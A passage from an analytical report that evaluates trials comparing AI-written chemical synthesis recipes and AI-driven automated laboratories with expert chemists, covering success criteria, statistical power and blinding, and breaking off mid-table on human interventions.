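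Discovered Materials is now trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe. If the recipe works, the success rate will be 100% of the recipes attempted but only about 0.2% of the materials proposed. We still won't know how many of the rejected recipes could have worked, since nobody plans to run them. The company deserves credit for announcing the attempt beforehand, because that makes a failure harder to overlook.

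Failures at the bench often go unpublished too. Moosavi, Chidambaram and colleagues (2019), in *Capturing chemical intuition in synthesis of metal-organic frameworks*, wanted to train a model on the failed attempts that precede a successful synthesis. Chemists usually leave these out of their papers, so they had to recreate a typical series of failures for HKUST-1, a porous crystal. Trials of AI-written procedures face the same problem, because a team that makes a new compound with a model's procedure has a result worth publishing, while a team whose synthesis fails may move on to another target. Published trials will therefore tend to overstate how often such procedures work, even if every paper is accurate.

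Researchers can avoid much of this bias by fixing the experiments in advance. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026) reports 240 syntheses, covering eight oxide materials under the same 30 sets of conditions. The data include the failures because every combination had to be run. The language model ranked the recipes but did not write them, so the results don't provide a success rate for AI-written procedures. But a trial of written procedures could also fix its targets and number of attempts before anyone sees the results.

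### The reported results side by side

The table lists the trials that people ran without an expert arm. It excludes campaigns in which robots chose and ran the experiments.

| Trial | Targets | Human changes before the run | Attempts | Result and criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC | More than 35 new organic compounds made; method of selection unclear | Unclear | About 49, if each target had one attempt | 71% success; criterion unclear |
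| ReTRACE | Two complex drug-containing molecules | Order of reactions, starting materials and reagents | Two revised routes | Both compounds isolated |
| Duke semiconductors | Three well-studied materials | Unclear; the group supplied the limits of its equipment | Three | Three single layers grown |
| Duke MXene | One material, by a method new to the group | Unclear | About 25 runs | Characteristic signal seen; structure unconfirmed |
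| Chemma | One new coupling reaction | People and model chose conditions together | Up to 15 runs | Product isolated in 67% yield |
| Material Discovery Bench | More than 500 proposed materials | Judge rejected all recipes but one | One, under way | No result yet |

An attempt could be a run in the MXene search, a revised seven-step route or a single reaction with a procedure from MOSAIC, so it would be a mistake to combine the results into one success rate. The 67% for Chemma is the yield of one successful reaction, not a success rate.

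The table also contains no trial in which most targets failed. This could mean that the models are good, that researchers chose targets the models could handle, or that unsuccessful trials remain unpublished. All three are probably true to some extent, but the published results aren't enough to determine how much each contributes.

### How often human-written procedures fail

Procedures written by people also fail. The best figure for how often is still the 7.5% of submitted articles that *Organic Syntheses* rejected because its editors could not reproduce the results. The implied 92.5% success rate is not directly comparable with MOSAIC's 71% because the two figures measure different things.

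The journal's editors check only whether procedures that worked in the authors' laboratories also work in another. MOSAIC's procedures were for compounds that nobody had made, so none had worked before. For a fair comparison, a second laboratory would need to repeat the MOSAIC procedures that worked. The success rate might well be much higher than 71%, because the first trial would already have removed the procedures that failed.

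The human equivalent of the 71% figure is the share of chemists' first-draft procedures that work when they try to make a new compound, but this is rarely recorded. A chemist who gets no product changes something, such as the solvent, and tries again, and the paper eventually describes the version that worked. The failure rate of published procedures is therefore weak evidence of how often chemists write a procedure that works the first time.

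The criteria for success differ too. If a procedure with a stated yield of 60% gave a pure product in only 30% yield, it would fail at *Organic Syntheses* but pass in a trial that counts any new compound as a success. However, the journal's checkers often modify the conditions, and we don't know whether anyone did the same for MOSAIC's procedures.

The unit of counting also differs. An article in *Organic Syntheses* may describe several reactions in a row, and the editors have to reproduce them all. If MOSAIC's 71% refers to single reactions, and each succeeds or fails independently, a sequence of three would work from start to finish only 0.71³ ≈ 36% of the time. In practice, chemists would try to repair a failed step before giving up on the sequence.

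*Organic Syntheses* is also more careful than most of the literature, and ordinary papers are probably less reliable. Pagel and colleagues ran six published syntheses on robots. One failed, and a chemist could not reproduce it either, though six syntheses are too few to estimate a failure rate. Missing details often cause problems. Wang told Sun Tao that many published results for two-dimensional materials depend on particular equipment, modifications and working habits, and may not be reproducible in another laboratory.

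Models learn from published procedures, so these problems affect them too. A model may copy a temperature that was right only for one furnace, or leave out a precaution that the original chemists took for granted. A failed run could therefore result from errors in the model, the literature it learned from, or both.

The most direct way to get a fair human baseline is to have a chemist and a model write procedures for the same targets, then run both sets under the same rules. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University did this in *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026).

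## Trials that pit AI recipes against expert recipes

Gregory Bassen and colleagues, who ran the Johns Hopkins trial, concluded in *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* that the chemist and the model performed similarly. The trial was too small to establish this, though it may well be true, and parts of its design make the result hard to apply to other chemists, models or compounds.

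### How the trial worked

The targets were Ruddlesden–Popper oxides, a family of crystals with the general formula Aₙ₊₁BₙO₃ₙ₊₁, where A and B are metals. In these crystals, stacks of n layers with the structure of the mineral perovskite alternate with layers that resemble rock salt. With strontium and titanium, n = 1 gives Sr₂TiO₄ and n = 2 gives Sr₃Ti₂O₇. Chemists have made many members of this family and have reason to expect more, so the researchers could test both sides on 12 known compounds and 9 that nobody had reported.

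For each target, one chemist wrote a recipe based on knowledge of how such materials form. The model received a short prompt, such as a request for a synthesis procedure for barium cerate (BaCeO₃) with a note that a polycrystalline product was acceptable. Members of the laboratory then ran each recipe twice, as trials A and B, using only the written text. They examined the products by powder X-ray diffraction (PXRD), which identifies crystalline solids by their X-ray scattering patterns.

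If neither side's recipe worked, both sides used the results to write new ones. An unreported target also went to a second round if the first left unidentified peaks in the X-ray pattern, to try to isolate whatever caused them.

A recipe for a known compound counted as a success if PXRD detected that compound in the product, even as a minor component. For an unreported compound, evidence of a new phase (a distinct crystalline solid) in the PXRD pattern was enough, even if it was not the intended one.

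### Two recipes for barium cerate

The two recipes for barium cerate start from the same ingredients but differ in most other respects.

| | Chemist | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | Barium carbonate (properly dried) and cerium dioxide | Barium carbonate and cerium dioxide |
| Mixing | "Thoroughly" | With a mortar and pestle or a ball mill |
| Container | Not specified | Alumina crucible, or platinum if available |
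| Atmosphere | Flowing oxygen | Air |
| First heating | 900 °C for 12 hours | 900–1000 °C for 8–10 hours |
| Second heating | 1000 °C for 12 hours, if the first was not enough | 1200–1400 °C for 10–12 hours |
| Rate of heating | 100 °C per hour | 3–5 °C per minute (180–300 °C per hour) |

Both recipes gave pure barium cerate. The researchers took this as a sign that the compound forms easily under a wide range of conditions, which also makes it a poor target for telling a good recipe from a mediocre one.

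The model's recipe is more detailed but leaves more choices to the operator. The operator has to pick a temperature between 1200 and 1400 °C, and if the choice affects the outcome, the operator is partly responsible for it. In the second round, the model's recipe for Ba₂CeO₄ offered different methods. Trial A heated the mixed powders directly and succeeded, while trial B used a flux (a molten salt that dissolves the ingredients) and failed. The results count these trials as repeats of one procedure, although they tested two different ones.

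The chemist's recipe has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out details such as the crucible. The operators were the chemist's collaborators and probably knew what the chemist would have used, but operators who had never worked with the chemist might have found the model's recipe easier to follow.

### What each side made

The paper reports success rates with standard errors. The counts below are inferred from those figures and the paper's account of individual compounds.

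| Targets and rounds | Chemist | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Known, round one | 20 of 24 trials (83%, standard error 8) | 18 of 24 (75%, standard error 9) |
| Unreported, round one | 3 of 18 (17%, standard error 9) | 4 of 18 (22%, standard error 10) |
| Known, both rounds | 22 of 28 (79%, standard error 8) | 20 of 28 (71%, standard error 9) |
| Unreported, both rounds | 8 of 36 (22%, standard error 7) | 5 of 36 (14%, standard error 6) |

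Nine of the 12 known compounds formed with both the AI's and the experts' recipes in round one. Neither side made La₄Ni₃O₁₀ in that round because their temperatures and oxygen pressures were too low, but both succeeded in round two. Neither side ever made Sm₂CoO₄. The only reported synthesis of that compound used a laser-heated method, and the researchers suspect that ordinary heating of powders did not mix the ingredients well enough.

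The remaining compound, LaNiO₃, accounts for the whole gap between the chemist and the model. It needs strongly oxidising conditions, which the model's recipe did not provide. The chemist used a recently developed flux method (the paper cites Bassen et al., a 2026 preprint). This method may not have been in the model's training data, so the chemist's advantage could reflect inside knowledge rather than better judgement.

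Among the unreported targets, the first-round successes came from Ba₂TbO₄ and Ba₂CeO₄. The model led by one trial, which is no larger than the variation between the chemist's two trials of Ba₂CeO₄, where the same recipe gave different results. The researchers could not explain this variation, but they suggest differences in furnace temperature, humidity or the quality of the ingredients.

The abstract presents the last two rows of the table as "round two" results, but the standard errors show that the row for unreported compounds includes both rounds. A rate of 22% from 18 trials would have a standard error of 10 points, not 7. In round two alone, the chemist's recipes for these compounds would have succeeded in 5 of 18 trials and the model's in 1 of 18. If the two sets of recipes were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 18% of the time.

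Pooling the rounds also makes the second one look harmful, because the rules allowed a second try only for compounds that both sides had failed to make. The chemist's success rate for known compounds fell from 83% to 79% and the model's from 75% to 71%, although each had made one more compound. After two rounds, the chemist had made 11 of the 12 known compounds and the model 10. The model got no second try at LaNiO₃, because the chemist had already made it.

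### What a gap of eight points can tell us

For the known compounds in round one, the chemist led the model by 8.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 ± 22.9, or about −15 to +31 points. The chemist could therefore be much better than the model or somewhat worse. This assumes the two rates are independent, so that their standard errors combine to give a standard error for the difference of √(7.6² + 8.8²) = 11.7 points.

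This calculation treats all the trials as independent, which they weren't. For every known compound in round one, trials A and B of the same recipe gave the same result, so the second trial added little information about the success rate. If each recipe counts once, the chemist succeeded with 10 of 12 and the model with 9 of 12, and the standard errors rise to 11 and 12.5 percentage points.

On the other hand, both sides attempted the same compounds, which makes the comparison fairer and more precise. A compound that both sides or neither side can make affects both success rates equally, so it does not change the difference between them. The evidence about which side is better comes only from compounds that one side made and the other did not, and round one had only one of these, LaNiO₃.

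One such compound is weak evidence that either side's recipes are better. A sign test calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each side were equally likely to win each of these compounds. At least six of them must favor the same side for the result to reach the usual 5% significance level, since the probability of six out of six in either direction is 2 × 0.5⁶ = 3%.

Researchers can work out beforehand how many trials they need. The power of a trial is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if that difference exists. For two independent groups, a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of trials in each group is approximately

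n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. To tell 80% from 70%, each side needs 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21)/0.01, or about 290 trials. With 24 independent trials per side, the chance of detecting this difference is only about one in eight. A trial of that size has 80% power only for a very large gap, such as 83% against 47%.

Comparing both sides on the same targets can reduce the number considerably. Suppose that both succeed on 65% of targets, only the chemist succeeds on 15%, only the model on 5%, and neither on the remaining 15%. The overall rates are again 80% and 70%. If D is the share of targets on which the results differ (0.20) and d is the gap between the rates (0.10), the number of targets needed is

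n = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²))² / d²

which comes to about 154. Running one recipe from each side for every target would take 308 syntheses instead of 580.

### "No difference detected" does not mean "equal"

The Johns Hopkins researchers called the chemist and the model similar when their rates were within one standard error of each other. Standard errors are larger in small trials, so researchers using this test are more likely to find the two similar in a small trial than in a large one.

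Because of the rule, the paper also describes two gaps of the same size differently. The chemist leads by 8.3 points both on known compounds in round one and on unreported compounds over both rounds. The paper describes the two sides as about equally good in the first case, but says the human outperformed the model in the second. Again assuming independence, the 95% interval for the second gap is about −9 to +26 points, so neither gap is strong evidence of a real difference.

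To show that a model is about as good as a chemist, researchers need to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. For example, a laboratory might accept a model whose success rate is up to 10 points lower because its recipes cost almost nothing to write. The whole confidence interval for the shortfall would then have to fall below 10 points. If the model and the chemist both succeed 80% of the time, about 250 independent attempts each would give an 80% chance of ruling out a shortfall of 10 points. The Johns Hopkins confidence interval extends to a shortfall of 31 points.

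The model's recipes produced nine of 12 known compounds at the first attempt, which is good evidence that it can write working recipes for well-studied oxides. The trial provides only weak evidence about how the model compares with a specialist.

### One chemist on both sides

According to the paper's list of contributions, Bassen designed all the human recipes, generated the model's recipes, helped with the syntheses and, with a colleague, analysed the PXRD data. The paper does not report that anyone was blinded to the source of the recipes. An analyst who knows a recipe's source may unintentionally look harder for a faint peak or dismiss it more quickly, though there is no sign that anyone favoured either side.

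The AI recipes were also compared with those of only one chemist, who specialises in discovering compounds in structural families of this kind. An average solid-state chemist might have done worse, and a model given access to the literature or a more careful prompt might have done better. The main text does not name the model that wrote the recipes, so readers can't easily judge how out of date the result is.

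A separate comparison of several models includes OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but it covers only the maximum temperature in each recipe. For Ba₂TbO₄, all the models chose a temperature within 100 °C of the chemist's. The unidentified phase had formed between 1125 and 1360 °C, so the researchers inferred that every model would probably have found it. That is reasonable, but other settings also matter, and the comparison did not involve running the other models' recipes.

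Counting any detected amount of the target as a success hides differences in purity, because a product that is 95% target and one that is 20% target count equally. Both sides got credit for La₃Ni₂O₇, although it was not the main phase in either product. Excluding it would take two successes from each side and leave the gap unchanged, but purity differences in other compounds might change the comparison. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* measured purity for 240 syntheses and shows how impure solid-state products can be. Two of its eight target materials reached at most 41% and 27% of the product under any of the conditions tested, yet both would have counted as successes at Johns Hopkins.

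For unreported compounds, what counts as success is even further from making the target. The unidentified peaks from Ba₂TbO₄ and Ba₂CeO₄ fit particular unit cells (the repeating blocks of a crystal), but the researchers have not solved the structures and left them for others to solve. Some of the other targets may be impossible to make in bulk, so a low success rate on them may be due more to the chemistry than to the recipes. For example, the researchers thought Ba₅Ce₄O₁₃ much less likely to form than Ba₄Ce₃O₁₀.

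The trial did produce one confirmed new structure, Ba₃PtO₅, but by accident. The unidentified peaks from Ba₂TbO₄ led the chemist to try growing single crystals in a flux, and the barium carbonate reacted with the platinum crucible instead of the terbium oxide. A second new crystal appeared after someone cleaned the crucible with acid and left the liquid to evaporate, which no recipe called for.

The abstract credits Ba₃PtO₅ to a "collaborative human-LLM effort", but the model contributed little, since its first-round recipe for Ba₂TbO₄ had given the same unidentified peaks as the chemist's. The trial also can't measure the benefit of collaboration, because no group made a second attempt without seeing the other side's results. Both sides might have found better conditions for La₄Ni₃O₁₀ from their own failures alone.

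### Four chemists against GPT-5.1

In spring 2026, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues at the University of Liverpool had four chemists from their group compete against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to find the mixture that produced the most hydrogen under a lamp (*Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*). Each mixture could contain up to ten of 25 components, including light-absorbing particles, a platinum salt and several surfactants. A mobile robot prepared and measured every mixture in the same way, so the trial tested how well each side chose ingredients and amounts, not whether it could write a full procedure.

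The chemists and GPT-5.1 both started with the results of 23 batches of 16 mixtures, which the model had chosen, and then had ten more batches each. GPT-5.1 ran its ten batches twice, the second time with a revised prompt and closer human monitoring. The researchers then made each side's best mixtures 15 more times. The chemists' mixture averaged 126 µmol of hydrogen per hour (standard deviation 8). The model's two best mixtures averaged 117 and 103 (standard deviations 17 and 15).

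The chemists' mixture has a clear lead over the weaker of the model's mixtures, with a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 32 µmol per hour. Its lead over the better one is less certain, with an interval of −1 to 19. The 15 repeats compare only the mixtures, and don't measure how much the chemists' result would vary if they, or four other chemists, did the whole search again. The model's two searches ended 14 µmol per hour apart, which is more than the chemists' lead over the better one. To compare the chemists with the model, the researchers would need several searches by different teams and several by the model.

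A model's part of the experiment is much easier to repeat than a team of chemists' part, because the chemists remember what happened the first time. Yeow and colleagues restarted GPT-5.1 20 times from the beginning of the contest and compared the first batches it proposed, without running them. The batch that the robot had made was typical of these, so the model had not simply had a bad start.

Software problems caused some of the model's shortfall. In its first search, GPT-5.1 relied on the wrong earlier results and went back to a mixture with 0.5 mL of platinum solution. That mixture had been best with an hour of light, but 1.25 mL had worked better in the 15-minute tests used for the contest. The error affected the rest of the search. The chemists tried larger amounts of platinum solution, testing 1.5 to 2.0 mL in their last batch. Yeow and colleagues attributed the model's error to its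 limited context window (the amount of text it can process at once) and to failures of its data-analysis tool. A newer model with more reliable tools might have avoided it.

The chemists also had information that the model lacked. They had seen physical changes in some mixtures, but the model received only numbers, and the researchers chose not to tell it about the changes during the contest. The chemists recorded about 35 person-hours of reading, discussion and planning for their ten batches. They also built on the model's earlier batches, which had shown that one surfactant greatly increased hydrogen production. Their winning mixture kept that surfactant but used a different light absorber and more platinum.

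### What a stronger trial would need

A better trial would use targets that neither the chemists nor the model's developers had chosen. Very easy and impossible compounds are nearly useless for the comparison, so a pilot study could help find targets of intermediate difficulty. The targets should also require different conditions. In the study of 240 syntheses, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the hotter of two recipes in 72% of the pairs that differed in peak temperature. Most of the materials formed better at high temperatures, but one formed only at low ones. If every target needed a hot furnace, the trial couldn't distinguish expertise from a habit of recommending more heat.

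Some of the targets should be unpublished, so the model can't have learned the answers. Altrove, the company that ran the 240 syntheses, has named only one of its eight materials. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly picked the recipe that gave the purer product 78% of the time for known materials and 62% of the time for new ones. The difference was not statistically conclusive with so few materials, but it is large enough that a trial should report the two groups separately, as the Johns Hopkins researchers did.

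Several chemists should write recipes independently. If chemists' true success rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, a trial with one chemist can estimate the average rate for chemists only with an uncertainty of about 20 points in either direction, however many compounds it includes. With five chemists, the uncertainty falls to about 9 points. The model should also write more than one recipe per target in separate runs, because its answers vary too, and nobody should pick the best-looking one.

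The chemists and the model should have the same access to the literature and software, the same list of equipment and a stated time limit. The limits can differ, since a model can write a recipe in seconds, but the report should say how long each side took. Adding a group of chemists who can consult the model would be useful, since many laboratories would use it that way.

Anyone could tell the two barium cerate recipes apart by their length and style, so removing the authors' names would not be enough to blind the trial. Both sides could fill in the same form, with a single value for each temperature, time and atmosphere. An editor who takes no further part in the trial could check the forms and return incomplete ones to their authors. The operators would then receive numbered recipes in random order and randomly assigned furnaces, and the analysts would see only numbered X-ray patterns.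 A robot can do some of this work, as one did at Liverpool, but people still have to interpret ambiguous measurements without knowing which recipe produced them.

Researchers comparing AI and expert recipes should fix the criterion for success before the first run. For a solid, the criterion could be that the target makes up at least 90% of the crystalline product by weight. They also need a rule for samples that can't be measured, such as the seven in Altrove's study that fused to their crucibles, evaporated or got lost. A sample that fused to its crucible under the recipe's conditions should normally count as a failure, while one that an operator lost should be run again. Each side should get a second attempt after its own failure, whatever the other side's result.

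Recording purity as well as success or failure would make better use of each synthesis. If the difference in purity between two recipes for the same target has a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting an average difference of 10 points with 80% power takes about 7.84 × (30/10)² = 71 targets, or 142 syntheses with one recipe from each side. Altrove ran 240 syntheses for a single study, so a trial of this size is practical. Even the 308 syntheses needed to compare success rates of 80% and 70% would exceed Altrove's total by only about a quarter.

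## Agents that plan and run experiments in automated laboratories

In most of the trials so far, a person chose the target and a model wrote a recipe for it. Some self-driving laboratories now start from a much vaguer goal, such as improving a type of reaction, and have a model propose the experiments. Molecule.one, a company in San Francisco and Warsaw, worked this way with OpenAI in spring 2026 and with Google DeepMind that autumn. Both projects produced promising chemistry, but neither was designed to measure how often a model's procedures work.

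### The loop, step by step

An agent connected to an automated laboratory usually goes through six steps:

1. Goal: people state what they want, for example a higher yield of aspirin.
2. Proposal: a language model suggests ideas, such as a different acid catalyst, and ranks them.
3. Plate design: software turns an idea into a grid of small reactions. A plate is a tray with 96 or 384 wells, and each well holds one reaction.
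4. Execution: robots fill the wells, and the laboratory keeps the plate at a set temperature for a set time.
5. Analysis: an instrument measures what each well contains, and software estimates the yields.
6. Next round: the model receives the results and proposes further experiments.

The plate design determines what anyone can learn from the results. If eight new catalysts all give aspirin in about 80% yield, it is hard to judge whether any of them is an improvement unless some wells contain the usual catalyst, which might give 85%.

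A misread result at the fifth step can misdirect every later round. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) reports a test of this step. An agent operated an instrument that separates a mixture and weighs the molecules in each part, and used it to compare oxidants for making an organic dye. Its ranking matched that of a conventional script, and organic chemists agreed with its judgements about which experiments had failed. In a simulation with the stored data, the agent also chose the order in which to measure the wells, and reached the best one at about its seventh measurement. A random order, which is easy to beat, would take 14.5 measurements on average (which implies 28 wells). The agent's ordering would save instrument time but no reactions, because the robot had already filled the wells.

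### Coscientist, LLM-RDF and ChemAgents

Gabe Gomes's group at Carnegie Mellon University built Coscientist in 2023, using GPT-4 with modules for searching the web, reading equipment manuals and writing code. Stoughton's *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner* reports that it first drew coloured patterns on a 96-well plate. It then had to identify coloured liquids from the light they absorbed, and the researchers gave it a hint. For its final task, it designed a Suzuki coupling and a Sonogashira reaction, both of which join carbon atoms, in less than four minutes. When its code for a heating and shaking device failed, it consulted the manual and corrected the code without help. The team supplied the chemicals, and a researcher analysed the samples and found the spectral signs of both reactions. These signs meet the most lenient criterion for success, since they do not establish how much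 product could be isolated.

LLM-RDF (2024) divided the work among six GPT-4 agents, including separate agents for searching the literature, designing experiments, running hardware and interpreting results. Its main demonstration covered a copper-catalysed oxidation of alcohols to aldehydes, from the literature search through automated screening to making and purifying a larger batch. ChemAgents (2025) used an open Llama model as a manager that passed tasks to four other agents, one of which operated a robotic laboratory. The system's tasks ranged from making and measuring a single material to searching for better ones, and it later ran light-driven organic reactions in a second laboratory. Kumar and colleagues classify both as experimental systems and Coscientist as a tool-using agent.

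People gave all three systems fairly specific tasks. The Molecule.one projects left the choice of research question largely to the model.

### GPT-5.4 and the Chan–Lam coupling

The Chan–Lam coupling uses copper to join a nitrogen atom in one molecule to a carbon atom that carries a boronic acid group in another. It works under mild conditions but gives poor yields with primary sulfonamides, which are used to make anticancer drugs, antimicrobials and diuretics. Their nitrogen is not very reactive, and much of the boronic acid breaks down before it can couple.

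According to OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), the project took three months, from the first prompt on 4 March to 4 June, when the team sent its results to outside experts. Scientists wrote prompts asking GPT-5.4 whether a general strategy could improve a type of reaction, and the model generated and ranked thousands of proposals. Jastrzębski describes three phases of this work in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*. After each one, chemists read the highest-ranked proposals and wrote new prompts to steer the model. In one prompt, they asked it to keep the same starting materials but explore different reaction conditions.

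OpenAI also published the model's reasoning, but in a rewritten form that is only a rough guide to how the model reached its idea. The text starts with ordinary amines, then turns to primary sulfonamides because chemists already had methods of the proposed kind for ordinary amines.

The chemists chose four proposals to test. One, OAI-M1-03, was to add a mild oxidant such as TEMPO, a stable compound that chemists already use in other copper-catalysed reactions. OpenAI reports that experiments confirmed OAI-M1-02 and OAI-M1-04 and disproved OAI-M1-01, but it was still analysing those three results in June and gave no yields for them.

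The accounts differ on how promising TEMPO looked at first. OpenAI says GPT-5.4 suggested that it could improve the reaction. Jastrzębski, who led the project at Molecule.one, writes that the system initially treated this as doubtful and TEMPO mainly as a way to study the mechanism. The model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority if fewer experiments had been available. If so, much of the credit belongs to a laboratory that had the capacity to test unlikely ideas. Molecule.one's *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction Campaign?* (2025) puts the company's output at 12,000 reactions a week, so the whole study needed less than a week of capacity.

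### Ten thousand small reactions

In *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues combined 12 sulfonamides with 8 boronic acids, giving 96 pairs. They tested 53 sets of conditions on every pair in the first round (5,088 reactions) and 52 in the second (4,992 reactions), or 10,080 reactions in total. Each reaction had a volume of 28.6 µL and could make at most about 0.4 µmol of product, roughly 36,000 times less than the aspirin recipe.

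| Round and mixture | Mean estimated yield | Reactions above 30% yield |
|---|---|---|
| First round, no added oxidant | 12.2% | 9.9% |
| First round, with 1 equivalent of TEMPO | 19.6% | 26.6% |
| Second round, no added oxidant | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| Second round, with 2 equivalents of TEMPO | 25.2% | 37.5% |

The second round used twice as much copper as the first, which is one reason its control did better. Within each round, the mixtures with and without TEMPO contained the same amount of copper.

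Picking the best of 52 mixtures tends to exaggerate how good it is, because the winner has usually had some luck. Luck is unlikely to explain all of TEMPO's effect, though, since TEMPO helped in both rounds and the mean yield generally rose with the amount added. Breakdown of the boronic acid, the main side reaction, fell from 37.3% to 30.2%. A cheaper compound related to TEMPO worked about as well, but two other related compounds did not.

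The claim that TEMPO beat nine other oxidants is a little weaker because Rzymkowski and colleagues, for sensible reasons, did not test all the oxidants under identical conditions. They used a full equivalent of the milder oxidants, including TEMPO, but only half an equivalent of the stronger ones, to avoid damaging the starting materials. Some of the stronger ones also needed water to dissolve.

The researchers estimated the yields by comparing the light absorbed by each product with that absorbed by a known amount of a reference substance. They used calculated values to correct for differences in how strongly molecules absorb light. If the correction is wrong for one product, its yield will be wrong by the same factor with and without TEMPO, so the ratio between the two yields will still be right. The share of reactions with yields above 30% is less reliable, because a wrong correction could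 cause a reaction to be wrongly counted as above or below 30%.

### Improvement over a baseline

The rise from 16.6% to 25.2% is the average improvement in yield across many pairs of starting materials, not the share of procedures that work. The project achieved its goal, but even with TEMPO, 60 of the 96 pairs yielded no more than 30%, too little for a chemist who needed a higher yield. Conversely, a model that copied a standard aspirin recipe would have a success rate near 100% without improving the yield.

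The number of pairs above 30% rose from 15 to 36, a difference of 22 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 10 to 34 points if we treat all the reactions as independent. The true interval could be wider, because one unusually responsive boronic acid affects 12 pairs, or narrower, because both mixtures were tested on the same pairs. Calculating it properly would require the result from every well. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, told Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, that the company had no plans to release the raw screening data.

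Results for individual compounds show how widely the benefit spread. OpenAI reports higher average yields for 88% of the boronic acids and 83% of the sulfonamides, or 7 of 8 and 10 of 12. (The preprint names only one sulfonamide that did slightly worse, which would make it 11 of 12.)

The size of an improvement also depends on the baseline. The control here was the same mixture without TEMPO, with oxygen from the air as the oxidant. The researchers took their starting conditions from another group's study of 3,904 reactions, which was a fair place to start. But the second round was mainly a search for the best way to use TEMPO, and an equally thorough search for the best mixture without it might have narrowed the gap. It probably would not have closed the gap, since adding more copper without TEMPO helped only a little.

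### From the screen to the bench

Very small reactions can behave differently from ordinary ones. For example, Byrski told Buntz that measured yields tend to be lower at the microlitre scale. Chemists therefore repeated 14 pairs by hand, using about 560 times as much sulfonamide and three times the concentration.

The first four pairs were not a random sample, since they had done relatively well with TEMPO in the screen. The mixtures without TEMPO also contained more copper, with 40% as many copper atoms as sulfonamide molecules, compared with 10% in the mixtures with TEMPO. These amounts had worked best for each type of mixture in the first round, so the experiment compared two tuned mixtures and did not isolate the effect of TEMPO. The table gives yields measured by NMR and how many times larger the result was with TEMPO, first by NMR and then by the light-absorption method used in the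 screen.

| Pair | Yield without TEMPO | Yield with TEMPO | Change by NMR | Change by light absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 33% | 3.3× | 3.7× |
| 2 | 27% | 59% | 2.2× | 3.2× |
| 3 | 49% | 42% | 0.9× | 0.8× |
| 4 | 36% | 99% | 2.8× | 3.0× |

NMR and light absorption showed improvement in the same pairs, but light absorption gave a larger gain each time. For the other ten pairs, the preprint gives only light-absorption results. OpenAI reports that yields more than doubled for eight of the 14 pairs. In two of those eight, yields rose only 2.1-fold, so NMR might have shown less than a doubling.

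The other ten pairs are the better test in most respects, because both mixtures had the same amount of copper and nine of the ten boronic acids had not appeared in the screen. With TEMPO, eight pairs improved, one did slightly worse, and one gave less than a quarter as much product. The two pairs that did not improve had electron-rich boronic acids, while all seven pairs with electron-poor boronic acids improved.

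Of the 14 pairs, 11 (79%) improved, with a 95% Wilson interval of 52% to 92%. A sign test, which ignores the size of each change, gives about a 6% chance of a split at least this uneven if TEMPO made no difference. The number of improvements at the bench is therefore only borderline evidence by itself. Since most gains were large and the screen results also favored TEMPO, the effect is very probably real. Byrski called the reaction immediately usable in drug discovery, which seems fair if chemists with an electron-rich boronic acid also try it without TEMPO.

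### Thirty-one days with Gemini

The second project was more open-ended, because Molecule.one and Google DeepMind wanted a new reaction rather than an improved version of an old one. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* says that Google's Gemini 4 and Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry agent, conceived and validated a new process in 31 days. The two companies announced it on 30 November 2026 with a preprint, *Near Autonomous Discovery of One-pot Carbon–Carbon Bond Formation*. In a one-pot process, all the reactions take place in the same vessel, with no purification between them.

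The fullest press account is Sizov (2026), *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті* ("A new AI-based discovery in chemistry"), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The project began on 2 October, when researchers asked the combined system for ideas in the way a professor might advise a graduate student. For example, they suggested looking at promising new reagents and asked for a one-pot process. Within three days, the system produced a detailed plan to join two common building blocks and then delete a nitrogen atom, leaving a direct bond between two carbon atoms.

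On 12 October, Maria planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and chemists then adjusted the plan. The robotic laboratory ran the experiments two days later, and Maria finished analysing the results six days after that. The results were disappointing. Some wells contained promising intermediates, but the nitrogen was still there in almost all of them. Chemists tested the products and found that two ingredients present in nearly every experiment were incompatible, which neither they nor the AI had noticed beforehand.

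One of the 384 experiments worked, and it did not use the problem ingredient. The chemists ran several experiments of their own, then told the system to replace that ingredient and adjust the other conditions. In the next automated set, 37 of 96 experiments succeeded (39%, Wilson interval 29% to 49%). In one of the last runs, six of seven one-pot experiments gave the intended change (86%, Wilson interval 49% to 97%). By 1 November, the researchers had results for a wide range of starting materials.

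Drafting the plan in half an hour was impressive, but speed did not limit the project. A single incompatibility spoiled nearly the whole plate because the plan used the same ingredient in almost every well. The few wells with a different ingredient showed that the reaction was possible, which saved the project. It may be worth reserving part of every first plate for alternatives to each essential ingredient, even when the model's output sounds confident.

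The press account gives counts but no yields, so it isn't clear how much product a successful experiment made. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* (2026), a trade news summary, reports that most of the products have no exact match in two large catalogues of drug-like compounds. That supports the claim that the process gives access to new molecules, but it doesn't show how well the process works.

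### Counting human interventions

Both projects call themselves "near-autonomous". The table lists what people did in each.

| Stage | OpenAI project | Google DeepMind project |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Wrote the prompts and the criteria for ranking proposals | Gave the system general guidance and asked for a one-pot process |
| Choosing an idea | Reviewed the best proposals after each of three phases, steered the model and chose four to test | Unclear |
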